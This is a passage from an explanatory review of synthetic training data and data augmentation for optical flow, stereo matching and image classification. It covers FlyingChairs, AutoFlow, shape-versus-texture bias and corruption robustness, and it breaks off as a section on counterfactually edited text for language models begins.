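The Sintel scores come from 133 pairs that the team kept out of training. On those pairs, training on FlyingChairs gave better results than even training on Sintel's own pairs, probably because FlyingChairs has about 22,000 pairs and Sintel's training set has only 908. Training on Driving gave by far the best results on KITTI and the worst on Sintel.

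### Shapes, motions and textures

To find out why the chairs worked so well, Mayer and colleagues replaced them with simpler shapes and added one complication at a time. They cut the shapes out of photographs and moved them over other photographs. This time they tested on all 1,041 Sintel pairs, where FlyingChairs scores 4.67 instead of 5.73, so the Sintel figures below aren't comparable with those above.

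| Training data | Sintel | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes that only slide | 5.29 | 17.69 |
| Polygons that only slide | 4.93 | 17.63 |
| Ellipses that only slide | 4.88 | 17.28 |
| Polygons and ellipses | 4.86 | 17.90 |
| + rotation | 4.79 | 18.07 |
| + change of size | 4.52 | 15.48 |
| + holes in the objects | 4.71 | 16.36 |
| + thin objects | 4.60 | 16.45 |
| + bending and stretching | 4.50 | 14.97 |
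| FlyingChairs | 4.67 | 16.23 |

Training on sliding boxes gave results only 13 per cent worse on Sintel than training on chairs. Letting objects grow and shrink helped most on KITTI, where the camera moves forward and everything ahead seems to expand. Bending and stretching helped there too, perhaps because they resemble how a solid object's outline changes as it turns. Adding holes to objects made the results slightly worse on both tests, and Mayer and colleagues suggest this is because objects in those tests rarely have holes. They give one score per dataset with no measure of spread, so differences as small as 0.1 may be due to chance.

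Textures mattered more than shapes on Sintel. The error was 5.85 when everything was covered with cells of flat colour, 5.08 with cloudy random noise and 4.57 with photographs. That range of 1.28 is wider than the whole range from sliding boxes to bending polygons. Realism helped at least in the textures, even though a polygon cut from a street photograph makes no sense as an object. Its surface still has the edges, patches and fine detail of a real object.

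Realistic lighting did not help much. The team rebuilt the chairs in 3D and rendered them in three ways. The error on Sintel was 4.41 without shading, 4.16 with fixed shading, and 4.22 with ray-traced shadows and highlights. Many of the chairs were a single flat colour, so any shading gave the network something to match from one frame to the next.

Data augmentation had a larger effect than any of these choices. The error fell from 7.66 without augmentation to 4.60 with random changes to both colour and geometry. Even an unlimited supply of new pairs didn't make up for leaving augmentation out.

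### Why the 3D scenes did worse

The sizes of the motions in FlyingChairs follow Sintel's distribution fairly closely, while FlyingThings3D has few small motions. When Mayer and colleagues doubled the motions in FlyingChairs, the error on Sintel rose from 4.60 to 4.99, and when they tripled them, it rose to 5.75.

This explains only part of the gap. On the full Sintel set, the network trained on FlyingThings3D was worse by 1.09 pixels. Pixels that move less than 10 pixels account for 0.59 of that. But the network was also worse on motions of 40 to 160 pixels, which FlyingThings3D covers well.

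The order of training also mattered. Chairs alone gave an error of 4.15 after extended training, and an even mix of both datasets gave 4.25. Training on chairs first and 3D scenes second gave 4.05, while the reverse order gave 4.60. Mayer and colleagues think the simple pictures teach a network to match points before the 3D scenes can give it confusing expectations about motion. Their slogan that "realism is overrated" therefore fits the first stage of training better than the second. Training on chairs and then 3D scenes became the standard recipe for optical flow.

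### Lens blur and sensor artefacts

The team did recommend copying the camera's faults, which is one kind of realism. They tested this on stereo matching, a closely related task in which the network estimates how far each point shifts sideways between pictures from two side-by-side cameras. Their stereo camera had cheap wide-angle lenses that blurred the edges of the picture. When they added similar blur and over-strong colours to FlyingThings3D, the network trained on it recovered much finer detail from the camera's pictures, especially near the edges. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth for that camera.

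Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. In the second test, adding the same fringes to the training pictures improved the score on KITTI by 5 per cent. The real benefit may be larger, because the fringes mostly affect the outlines of objects, where KITTI's laser measurements have gaps. The factory detectors likewise improved when their designers copied the real camera's lens.

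### Searching for the settings

Mayer and colleagues compared a few dozen datasets, each of which they had designed by hand. Sun, Vlasic and colleagues (2021), in *AutoFlow*, kept the flat pictures and handed the settings to a search program. Their renderer builds each pair of frames in layers:

1. It picks several images from a collection of real videos. One becomes the background, and the rest become foreground objects.
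2. It cuts each foreground object into a random polygon, which may have a hole, rounded corners or soft edges.
3. It gives each layer its own motion. Foreground objects can slide, turn, change size and warp like a rubber sheet, while the background only distorts slightly.
4. It moves the layers, stacks them from back to front, and may add motion blur and fog.

The program draws each value at random from a range, and the search adjusts the ranges. For example, an object's size changes by a factor of p^U, where U is a random number between −1 and 1. If p = 2, objects in the second frame are between half and twice their size in the first. If p = 1.1, their size changes by at most 10%.

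In domain randomization, the designer fixes the distribution p(ξ) of simulator settings and training looks for the best network weights θ. In AutoFlow, a list of ranges λ determines that distribution, and there are two problems, one inside the other:

θ(λ) = the θ that minimizes E[ ℓ(θ, ξ) ], with ξ ~ p_λ(ξ)

λ* = the λ that minimizes Ω(θ(λ)).

Here Ω is the network's error on a target dataset, by default the "final" version of Sintel, which includes blur and atmospheric effects. The inner problem is ordinary training on synthetic pairs. The outer problem adds a test on data from elsewhere, which the usual objective leaves out.

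Nobody can directly calculate how Ω changes with λ, so the program draws several sets of ranges from a normal distribution. It renders a dataset from each set, trains a network on each dataset and ranks the networks by their error on Sintel. Then it shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the sets whose networks ranked best, and draws again. Other teams use similar searches to choose augmentations for image classifiers and to tune simulators using real robot trials.

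The search needs a lot of computation. Its eight rounds of eight networks took about seven days on 48 graphics processors, or 336 processor-days. Within two days, it often found settings about 5 per cent less accurate than the final ones. Training each network for fewer steps also shortens the search, but lowers accuracy by roughly 3 per cent.

### What the searched data achieved

Sun and colleagues ran the search with RAFT, then a new and much more accurate network, and also trained the older PWC-Net on the same data. In the table, "clean" is the version of Sintel without blur or atmospheric effects.

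| Network | Training data | Sintel clean | Sintel final | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | FlyingChairs | 2.27 | 3.76 | 7.63 |
| RAFT | FlyingChairs, then FlyingThings3D | 1.68 | 2.80 | 5.92 |
| RAFT | AutoFlow | 1.95 | 2.57 | 4.23 |
| PWC-Net | FlyingChairs | 3.27 | 4.42 | 11.43 |
| PWC-Net | FlyingChairs, then FlyingThings3D | 2.39 | 3.90 | 9.81 |
| PWC-Net | AutoFlow | 2.17 | 2.91 | 5.76 |

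The 2.57 on Sintel final is biased in the search's favour, because the search chose its settings by their score on those same frames. The KITTI column is better evidence because the search never scored a network on KITTI. RAFT's error there was 45 per cent lower than with FlyingChairs, a larger drop than the 32 per cent on Sintel final. On clean Sintel, the standard two-stage recipe still gave RAFT a lower error.

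Sun and colleagues say that these comparisons aren't strictly fair, because implementations and training settings differ. Training settings can have a large effect. For example, two changes to PWC-Net's training procedure cut its error on Sintel final from 3.44 to 2.91.

Trained on only four AutoFlow image pairs, RAFT reached an error of 3.57 on Sintel final, slightly better than with 22,872 pairs from FlyingChairs. Without augmentation, which shifts, rotates and resizes the pairs during training, the error rose to 7.66. Augmentation gave the four pairs nearly the same distribution of motions as the full AutoFlow dataset, so the network saw far more variety than the original four contain.

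### Which settings mattered

Sun and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time without repeating the search. They trained these networks for a quarter as long as the network that scored 2.57, and reported the best of eight runs for each row.

| Change to the recipe | Sintel final | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 4.66 |
| No foreground objects | 5.74 | 9.02 |
| One foreground object instead of four | 3.07 | 5.22 |
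| No motion blur | 3.77 | 5.68 |
| No fog | 3.11 | 4.92 |
| No warping | 2.92 | 5.26 |
| Sharp-edged objects | 2.80 | 4.94 |
| Surfaces taken from Sintel | 2.88 | 4.75 |
| No geometric augmentation | 3.37 | 5.22 |
| No colour augmentation | 2.92 | 14.06 |

Without motion blur, AutoFlow's error on Sintel final was almost the same as that of FlyingChairs, which has no blur. Much of AutoFlow's advantage on that test may therefore come from a rough blur filter that a designer could have added by hand. On KITTI, though, AutoFlow without blur still beat FlyingChairs by almost two pixels.

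Copying the target's appearance didn't help. Using Sintel's own pictures as surface textures gave an error of 2.88 on Sintel, the same as using ordinary video frames at that resolution.

AutoFlow's motions also differ from those of its target, Sintel. AutoFlow has few small motions and many medium-sized ones, while most of Sintel's are small. A designer who had read Mayer and colleagues would have matched Sintel's distribution, as the makers of FlyingChairs roughly did. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring. Missing a 1-pixel motion entirely adds only about 1 to the total error, whereas misjudging a 60-pixel motion by a tenth adds 6. Training on larger motions therefore reduces the total error more. It doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy on small ones, since RAFT's error on motions of less than one pixel was 0.35 with AutoFlow and 0.43 with FlyingChairs.

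This shows that resemblance to the target doesn't reliably identify the best training data, as the distances between sets of cereal-box pictures also suggested. It doesn't quite contradict the earlier experiment, which used an older network and stretched Sintel-like motions only by a factor of two or three.

### The price of a target

A search can only improve what its score measures. When Sun and colleagues searched for training data that minimized error in the direction of motion, instead of the distance between predicted and true motion, the models trained on it did slightly better on small motions and worse on the largest.

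Dropping colour augmentation raised the error on Sintel final by only 6 per cent but tripled it on KITTI, where lighting changes more. AutoFlow's search kept the augmentation, but a search that had to save computing time, or that ended a little early, could have dropped it with little loss on Sintel, its target. The developers would have discovered the problem only when they tried the network on a real street.

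Tuning AutoFlow to one benchmark only slightly worsened its results on the other. Settings found by searching on KITTI gave errors of 4.33 on KITTI and 2.82 on Sintel final, while settings found by searching on Sintel gave 4.66 and 2.75. Sun and colleagues think the small number of adjustable ranges limits how closely the data can fit one target. A renderer with thousands of settings might fit its target more closely and do worse elsewhere.

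Mayer and colleagues had concluded, more pessimistically, that "there is no single best general-purpose training dataset". Both findings can be true. Driving is an extreme case because every scene has flat roads and a forward-moving camera, and AutoFlow's polygons can't represent anything so specific.

A harder problem is that the target benchmarks may not represent the real world well. Reijalt and colleagues collected 8,204 pairs of real frames, and people marked five points on each of 1,000 of those pairs. They tested published networks trained on FlyingChairs and then FlyingThings3D. Across all the networks, lower errors on Sintel, KITTI and Spring (a newer animated film) went with lower errors on the real frames. But among the networks that beat RAFT on those three tests, accuracy on the real frames stayed flat or got worse. Adding more synthetic data, in some cases over a million pairs,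 didn't reliably help.

This study compares networks rather than searched datasets, so it isn't direct evidence against AutoFlow. But researchers who keep the network designs that score best on Sintel are searching slowly by hand, and an automatic search on the same test could run into the same limit. Reijalt and colleagues also found that networks that did well on real scenes with changing light tended to do well on real video in general. Lighting had barely mattered in the experiment with chairs, but the light there never changed between frames the way it does when a lamp goes on.

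### Procedural stereo data in 2025 and 2026

In *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Zero-Shot Stereo Matching?*, Yan, Raistrick and Deng (2025) later repeated this kind of experiment on stereo matching with much better rendering. They used a program that generates furnished rooms, and added floating objects. They changed one setting at a time, rendered 5,000 image pairs for each version and trained a stereo network on them. The table gives the percentage of pixels with too large an error on three sets of real pictures, Middlebury (mostly indoor scenes), ETH3D and KITTI.

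| Training data | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 6.60 | 3.92 | 5.11 |
| No floating objects | 12.52 | 4.47 | 6.19 |
| No furniture | 8.35 | 4.39 | 6.28 |
| Only chairs floating | 5.29 | 3.64 | 7.02 |
| One matt material | 7.21 | 2.77 | 5.41 |
| Only metal and glass | 8.37 | 4.95 | 4.97 |
| Cameras 4 to 10 cm apart | 9.60 | 2.89 | 6.64 |
| Cameras 20 to 30 cm apart | 7.01 | 14.05 | 5.37 |
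| No added lighting variation | 6.91 | 3.81 | 5.45 |

Floating objects and realistic furniture both helped on all three tests, so the claim that "realism is overrated" was only partly right for stereo. Varying the lighting again made little difference, though Yan and colleagues note that the lighting in the test images may not vary much.

The distance between the cameras mattered a great deal. A point's sideways shift, in pixels, is

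shift = focal length × distance between cameras / distance to the point.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point 2 metres away shifts by 20 pixels if the cameras are 4 cm apart and by 200 if they are 40 cm apart. The full recipe covers that whole range. Using a narrow range of camera spacings limits the shifts in a network's training data, much as the choice of motions does in optical flow. Camera geometry was also among the most useful factors for robot arms.

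The full recipe isn't the best in any column of the table. Floating chairs suit indoor scenes, and shiny surfaces suit KITTI's cars. No single dataset was best everywhere, so the team sensibly chose the full recipe, which did reasonably well in every column.

They had picked their settings by these benchmark scores, so they also tested the final dataset of about 163,000 pairs on pictures they hadn't used for tuning. The tuning carried over to at least one new collection, which was of real driving scenes. A network trained on the dataset got 1.89 per cent of pixels wrong there, compared with 2.40 per cent for TartanAir, an older synthetic dataset that did best among the other training sets they tried.

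*SimpleProc* (Ma, Raistrick and Deng, 2026) returned to abstract scenes for multi-view stereo, in which a network estimates distances from several pictures of the same scene. Its program makes smooth, twisting shapes that resemble no real object and covers them with patterns of bricks, waves and random noise. SimpleProc split each of five real test collections in half, tuned the program on one half and reported scores on the other. AutoFlow's Sintel score had no such split. SimpleProc's scores still don't show how well its data would work on a sixth collection.

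With 8,000 training images, the abstract scenes gave 77.1 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 73.2 for the same number drawn from eight datasets made largely by artists or from scans. At full scale, training on 352,000 abstract images gave 80.0 per cent and training on the 692,000 curated images gave 81.8. The whole difference came from one collection of indoor scenes, where neighbouring pictures often don't overlap and a network has to guess using knowledge of rooms that abstract shapes can't supply.

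Their ablations also fit the earlier pattern. Fixing the camera's field of view at a narrow angle lowered accuracy from 75.9 to 69.4 per cent, while raising the number of lights from between 5 and 10 to a constant 80 added less than a point. But plain cubes, spheres and cylinders scored 5 points lower than the twisting shapes, so simple shapes fell further short here than boxes had for optical flow. Ma and colleagues kept whichever option had the best average, even when the difference was within the noise, so some of their smaller choices may be arbitrary. Rendering, including discarded versions, took about 25,600 processor-hours, roughly three times the computing time of AutoFlow's search.

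Other methods start from real photographs, so nobody has to design the scene. *Flow-Anything* (2025) turns single photographs into image pairs with known motion, and reports that a network trained from scratch on a small part of this data beat networks trained on synthetic datasets. When Reijalt and colleagues tested published models, the Flow-Anything model got 5.6 per cent of KITTI's pixels wrong, compared with 17.0 per cent for RAFT trained on FlyingChairs and FlyingThings3D. The two models were almost equally accurate on Sintel final. *Boosting Zero-shot Stereo Matching using Large-scale Mixed Images Sources* (2025) reports a similar advantage for stereo pairs made from single photographs. *GenOpticalFlow* (2026) takes real frames from the target datasets and generates a second frame for each, which ties the training data to the target even more directly than AutoFlow's search does.

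## Image classifiers: training for shape, and robustness to corrupted pictures

Designers randomize the surfaces of rendered objects so that a network will learn to rely on shape, which they expect to help it cope with unfamiliar pictures. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested both ideas on image classifiers, networks that name the main object in a photograph. Classifiers trained on pictures with scrambled textures did rely more on shape, and many also became more robust to noise and other damage, but later experiments suggest that their greater reliance on shape was mostly not the reason.

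### A cat with elephant skin

Many researchers assumed that convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. They made 1,280 such images, including a cat covered in elephant skin, with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. Ten people and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted the images into 16 categories.

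When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The four networks chose it between 17 and 43 per cent of the time, and the widely used ResNet-50 did so 22 per cent of the time. The team used only objects and textures that all four networks could recognise separately, so the difference wasn't simply due to the networks failing to recognise the objects.

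The team suspected that the training photographs caused the reliance on texture, because texture alone identifies most objects in ImageNet. A network that could see only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain most shapes, had the right answer among its top five guesses 70 per cent of the time. To remove this shortcut, the team repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of nearly 80,000. Repainting keeps the outlines but makes the texture uninformative. When the small-patch network was retrained and tested on repainted pictures, its top-five accuracy was only 10 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time.

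This ResNet-50 also beat the ordinary one on almost every distortion in the team's own tests, except blurring, though it had not been trained on any of these distortions. The team also reported corruption errors, where lower is better, on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of test photographs damaged in 15 ways, including noise, blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on undamaged photographs (%) | Corruption error |
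|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Repainted | 60.2 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 76.7 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on repainted pictures, which had the 81 per cent shape score, was no more robust on ImageNet-C than the ordinary network. It handled noise better but did much worse with several kinds of blur and with changes in brightness, partly because it was less accurate to begin with. Training on a mix of repainted and ordinary pictures did clearly improve robustness.

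Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gains to shape, since noise, rain and snow easily distort texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable. That is plausible, but repainting both makes texture useless for identifying the object and shows the network an enormous variety of colours and patterns.

### Separating shape from variety

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects. They trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes using six kinds of training data:

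- ordinary photographs
- repainted photographs
- edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines that a program extracts from photographs
- repainted edge maps, which have a painting's patterns but none of the photograph's own texture
- edge maps first and repainted photographs afterwards
- an even blend of each photograph with its repainted edge map.

The second half of training also included ordinary photographs for every network except the first. Every network identified about 87 per cent of undamaged pictures correctly, so differences in basic accuracy can't explain the results. The team counted how often each network identified the shape or the texture in 100 pictures where the two conflicted, and measured accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

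| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Blend of photographs and repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |

In the table, networks that relied more on shape were not consistently more robust. The rank correlation between shape answers and accuracy is −0.14, close to none. Compared with ordinary training, edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less robust. The blend gave the highest accuracy and the second-fewest shape answers. The four networks trained on painted styles all scored above 71 per cent, while the other two scored below 65.

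Mummadi and colleagues conclude that shape reliance is mostly a by-product, and that repainting works as strong data augmentation. They think repainting helps most when the pictures vary widely in appearance but still resemble natural photographs. Styles borrowed from other training photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings.

The team found the same pattern with 200 classes. Training first on edge maps and then on repainted photographs, rather than on repainted photographs alone, raised the number of answers that matched the shape from 273 to 337 out of 880, but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures from 52.4 to 47.7 per cent. Several other network designs showed the same pattern.

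One weakness in the evidence is that the ranking by shape depends on how reliance on shape is measured. Geirhos and colleagues measured it as shape answers divided by shape and texture answers combined. By that measure, the network trained on repainted photographs relies on shape the most (34 of 36, or 94 per cent), followed by the one trained on edge maps (75 per cent). This weakens the case against shape as a source of robustness, though the most robust network still scores only 63 per cent.

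The other is that the edge-map networks were trained less on varied pictures. In the second half of training, the team gave plain and repainted edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of photographs, because a higher weight lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. The network in the last row was trained on repainted photographs only in that second half, while the one in the third row was trained on them throughout. So the experiment shows that relying more on shape isn't enough to make a network robust, but it can't rule out that shape helps.

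The team also found that a network trained on ordinary photographs already has features that could make it robust. They left its filters unchanged and used corrupted pictures to adjust only the scale and offset in its normalization layers, which control how strongly later layers respond to each feature. Accuracy rose from 66.6 to 81.0 per cent on pictures with frost and from 43.0 to 77.3 per cent on blurred ones. The method requires knowing the corruption in advance, so it isn't a practical remedy. But the result suggests that the ordinary network was giving these useful features too little weight.

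### Two kinds of noise

If variety helps, designers still have to choose which kind to add. An obvious choice, training on images that look like the expected damage, can fail. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions (*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, 2018). Each network beat people by a wide margin on the distortion it had trained on, but often did badly on others.

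The most striking failure was in generalising between salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Networks trained on either one did little better than guessing on the other. Networks trained on every distortion except one of these two noises were right 11 to 14 per cent of the time on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70 per cent.

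One possible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves some pixels untouched. A network could learn to ignore the black and white dots and use the other pixels, but that doesn't help when every pixel has changed.

Geirhos and colleagues say the two kinds of noise don't look very different to people, but they never formally tested people on salt-and-pepper noise. Based on informal comparisons, they expected people to do about equally well on both.

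### Measuring how close an augmentation comes

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, replaced judgement by eye with a measurement called the minimal sample distance. It compares what an augmentation and a corruption each do to the features inside a trained network, as follows:

1. Train a classifier with only the usual augmentations, and let g(x) be the activity of its last hidden layer for picture x.
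2. Apply a transformation t to 100 pictures and average the change in activity. The result, f(t) = E[ g(t(x)) − g(x) ], is a list of numbers that describes the transformation.
3. Do this for 100 random versions of a corruption c, such as different strengths and patterns of noise, and average the results.
4. Draw 100,000 examples of the augmentation and find the one that comes closest to this average:

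distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖.

The team uses the closest example because a network can learn from rare ones. Suppose there is only one feature and a corruption raises it by 10. One augmentation always raises it by 6, and another changes it by anything from −12 to 12. The first augmentation's average change is 4 away from the corruption's, and the second's is 10 away. But the second occasionally raises the feature by almost exactly 10, so its minimal sample distance is close to zero. The Fréchet Inception distance, by contrast, would penalize the second augmentation for its wide range.

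In one test, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of pictures with motion blur and pictures with impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the picture. Accuracy on noisy pictures stayed high unless almost none of the training pictures were noisy.

They then took nine ordinary transformations, such as shifting, rotating and changing colours, and trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and the same 15 corruptions as ImageNet-C. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The measure worked poorly for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

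Some training augmentations resemble test corruptions with unrelated names. Several copies of a picture, shifted sideways and laid over one another, look like motion blur, and networks trained on such pictures handled motion blur better. Glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur for three published augmentation methods, probably because it moves pixels around at random. A designer who excluded blur from training to keep the test fair could still have prepared the network for glass blur by adding noise.

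These results don't show that the measure beats human judgement, because Mintun and colleagues never asked people to rate how similar the transformations look. Most of the matches make sense once you see the pictures. Intuition did better in at least one case. The measure put blue sample noise far from impulse noise, although the two corruptions are similar in concept, and every augmentation method the team tried on ImageNet helped with blue sample noise. The team suggests the measure may have failed because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones.

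Using the measure also takes time. On CIFAR-10, collecting the features took about as long as training a network. The measure's main use there was to explain why an augmentation worked and when it might stop working.

### Corruptions chosen to be different

Mintun and colleagues used the feature space to build a harder test of published augmentation methods. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples, and kept the ten furthest from those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that a network with default training made about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection method before seeing the augmentation methods' scores.

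AugMix overlays several chains of ordinary transformations, while Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the picture. DeepAugment distorts the picture's representation inside another network.

| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on new corruptions (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
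| Repainted pictures | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian lost most of its advantage while AugMix kept more than half. Repainting lost two-thirds of its gain, which is evidence against the idea that it had made the network more robust in general. Networks that got their robustness mainly from other sources, such as more training data, showed no consistent drop.

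The averages hide large differences between corruptions. Without blue sample noise and checkerboards, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had almost the same error as default training. The broader methods generally kept more of their gains, and an experiment on CIFAR-10 helps explain why. Training only on the AugMix examples most similar to the test corruptions raised accuracy by about 1 point, while training only on the least similar ones lowered it by about 5. Adding unrelated variety therefore does little harm as long as some relevant examples remain.

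Unlike the other methods, *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) uses a search program to choose its transformations. The program assembles small recipes, each with two operations such as rotating or shearing the picture, and sets the probability and strength of each operation. It looks for the set of recipes that gives a network the highest accuracy on held-out photographs, and training then picks one recipe at random for each picture. This raised the best accuracy on ImageNet from 83.1 to 83.5 per cent. The search resembles AutoFlow's, but it scored recipes on undamaged photographs, so any robustness to corruption was a side effect.

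### Predictive features that people can't see

Designers can deliberately vary only the features they notice, but classifiers use any feature that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed that these features include patterns invisible to people. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied pictures with tiny changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer.

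They define a feature f as useful if it goes with the label y (+1 or −1) on average, so that E[ y f(x) ] is above zero. It is robustly useful if this stays true after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A feature can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose each of 1,000 pixels equals 0.1y plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1, where y is the label, +1 or −1. A single pixel predicts the label poorly, but the sum of all the pixels has mean 100y and standard deviation √1000, or about 31.6, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(100/31.6), or 99.9 per cent. Shifting every pixel by 0.2 in the direction opposite to the label, which is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, changes the sum's mean to −100y and reduces its accuracy to 0.1 per cent.

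To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new label for each photograph, such as "cat" for a dog. They made tiny changes to the pixels, just enough for a trained network to see the new label's category, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the resulting training set looks completely mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The invisible changes must have contained real information about categories such as cats, because nothing else in the pictures predicted the new labels.

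They also built the opposite kind of dataset. They took a network trained to resist adversarial changes and altered pictures to keep mainly the features it used. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. The robustness came from the data, although no designer had listed which features to keep or remove.

Not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for such bugs. Their experiments don't directly explain failures on ImageNet-C, because small changes chosen by an opponent are a different problem from snow or blur.

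### Artificial damage and natural change

Robustness to artificial damage is mainly useful if it also helps with natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The natural shifts used only unmodified pictures, such as new photographs of the same classes, objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring video frames.

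They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one network scores 80 per cent on the standard test and 75 on a shifted one, while another scores 90 and 76. The second is better on the shifted test, but it also loses far more. The team fitted a curve β to classifiers trained without any special robustness method, which predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

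effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy).

By this measure, robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, and most methods designed to increase robustness provided no robustness to natural changes. Training on larger and more varied collections of pictures was the main exception, but it helped only slightly and unreliably. One network trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above the prediction, while another trained on 300 million pictures from Google scored 0.2 points below it.

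Networks trained to resist adversarial changes did better than predicted on neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 points on one test. But they were less accurate overall, and on those frames they scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the same kind of network trained normally, so the added robustness wasn't worth having for that purpose.

Mintun and colleagues note that Hendrycks and colleagues reached a conflicting conclusion in 2020 using other datasets. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the natural change resembles the artificial one. This would explain both results, but they didn't test it.

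### What the shape test measures

The networks in these experiments are now old, and their scores don't indicate how well current classifiers classify corrupted pictures. Researchers still disagree about shape, and much of the debate in 2025 and 2026 is about whether pictures like the elephant-skinned cat measure shape reliance at all.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) gives evidence that a higher score for choosing shape over texture can mean that a network relies less on texture, without being any better at recognising shape. Style transfer spreads the conflicting texture over the background as well as the object. When the researchers removed this texture from the background, ordinary networks classified pictures by shape more often, although neither the networks nor the objects' shapes had changed. The increase was as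 large as the one from training on repainted pictures.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) identifies another problem. The usual score measures only the balance between shape and texture, so a network that uses both well can get the same score as one that uses neither well. On the old test, adversarial training appeared to shift networks further towards shape than methods designed to teach shape. When the researchers measured the two cues separately, they found that adversarial training hadn't increased the use of either, while mixed augmentations had increased the use of both. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) goes further and rejects the original finding, based on controlled experiments that suppressed particular features.

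Some researchers still try to make networks more robust by getting them to rely on shape. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) proposes new training methods for this, and describes vision transformers, a newer type of network, as naturally tending to use global shape. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) avoids style transfer by testing networks on one set of pictures with the texture removed and another with the shape scrambled. Across a range of ImageNet classifiers, its shape scores correlated fairly well with its own estimate of robustness. But this comparison has the same limitation as the 2018 experiment, because classifiers that rely more on shape may also have been trained on more varied pictures.

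## Language models: edited sentences and disturbed tool calls

Repainting a photograph to make its texture useless as a clue also changes the rest of its appearance, whereas a person editing text can change only the words that decide the label. Counterfactually augmented data consists of ordinary examples plus copies edited just enough to make a different label correct. Since the rest of the text stays the same, a network should learn to use the words that differ and ignore the others. This worked fairly well for film reviews. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, edited examples were no better than the same number of ordinary ones, probably because the editors made too few kinds of changes.

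### The smallest edit that flips the label

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton hired editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each editor a film review labelled positive or negative and asked for a coherent version that fitted the opposite label, with no unnecessary changes. One reviewer had complained of "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and given 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8.

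The team then trained several classifiers on original reviews, edited reviews or both. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a simple classifier that only counts words and of BERT, a network already trained on a large amount of text.

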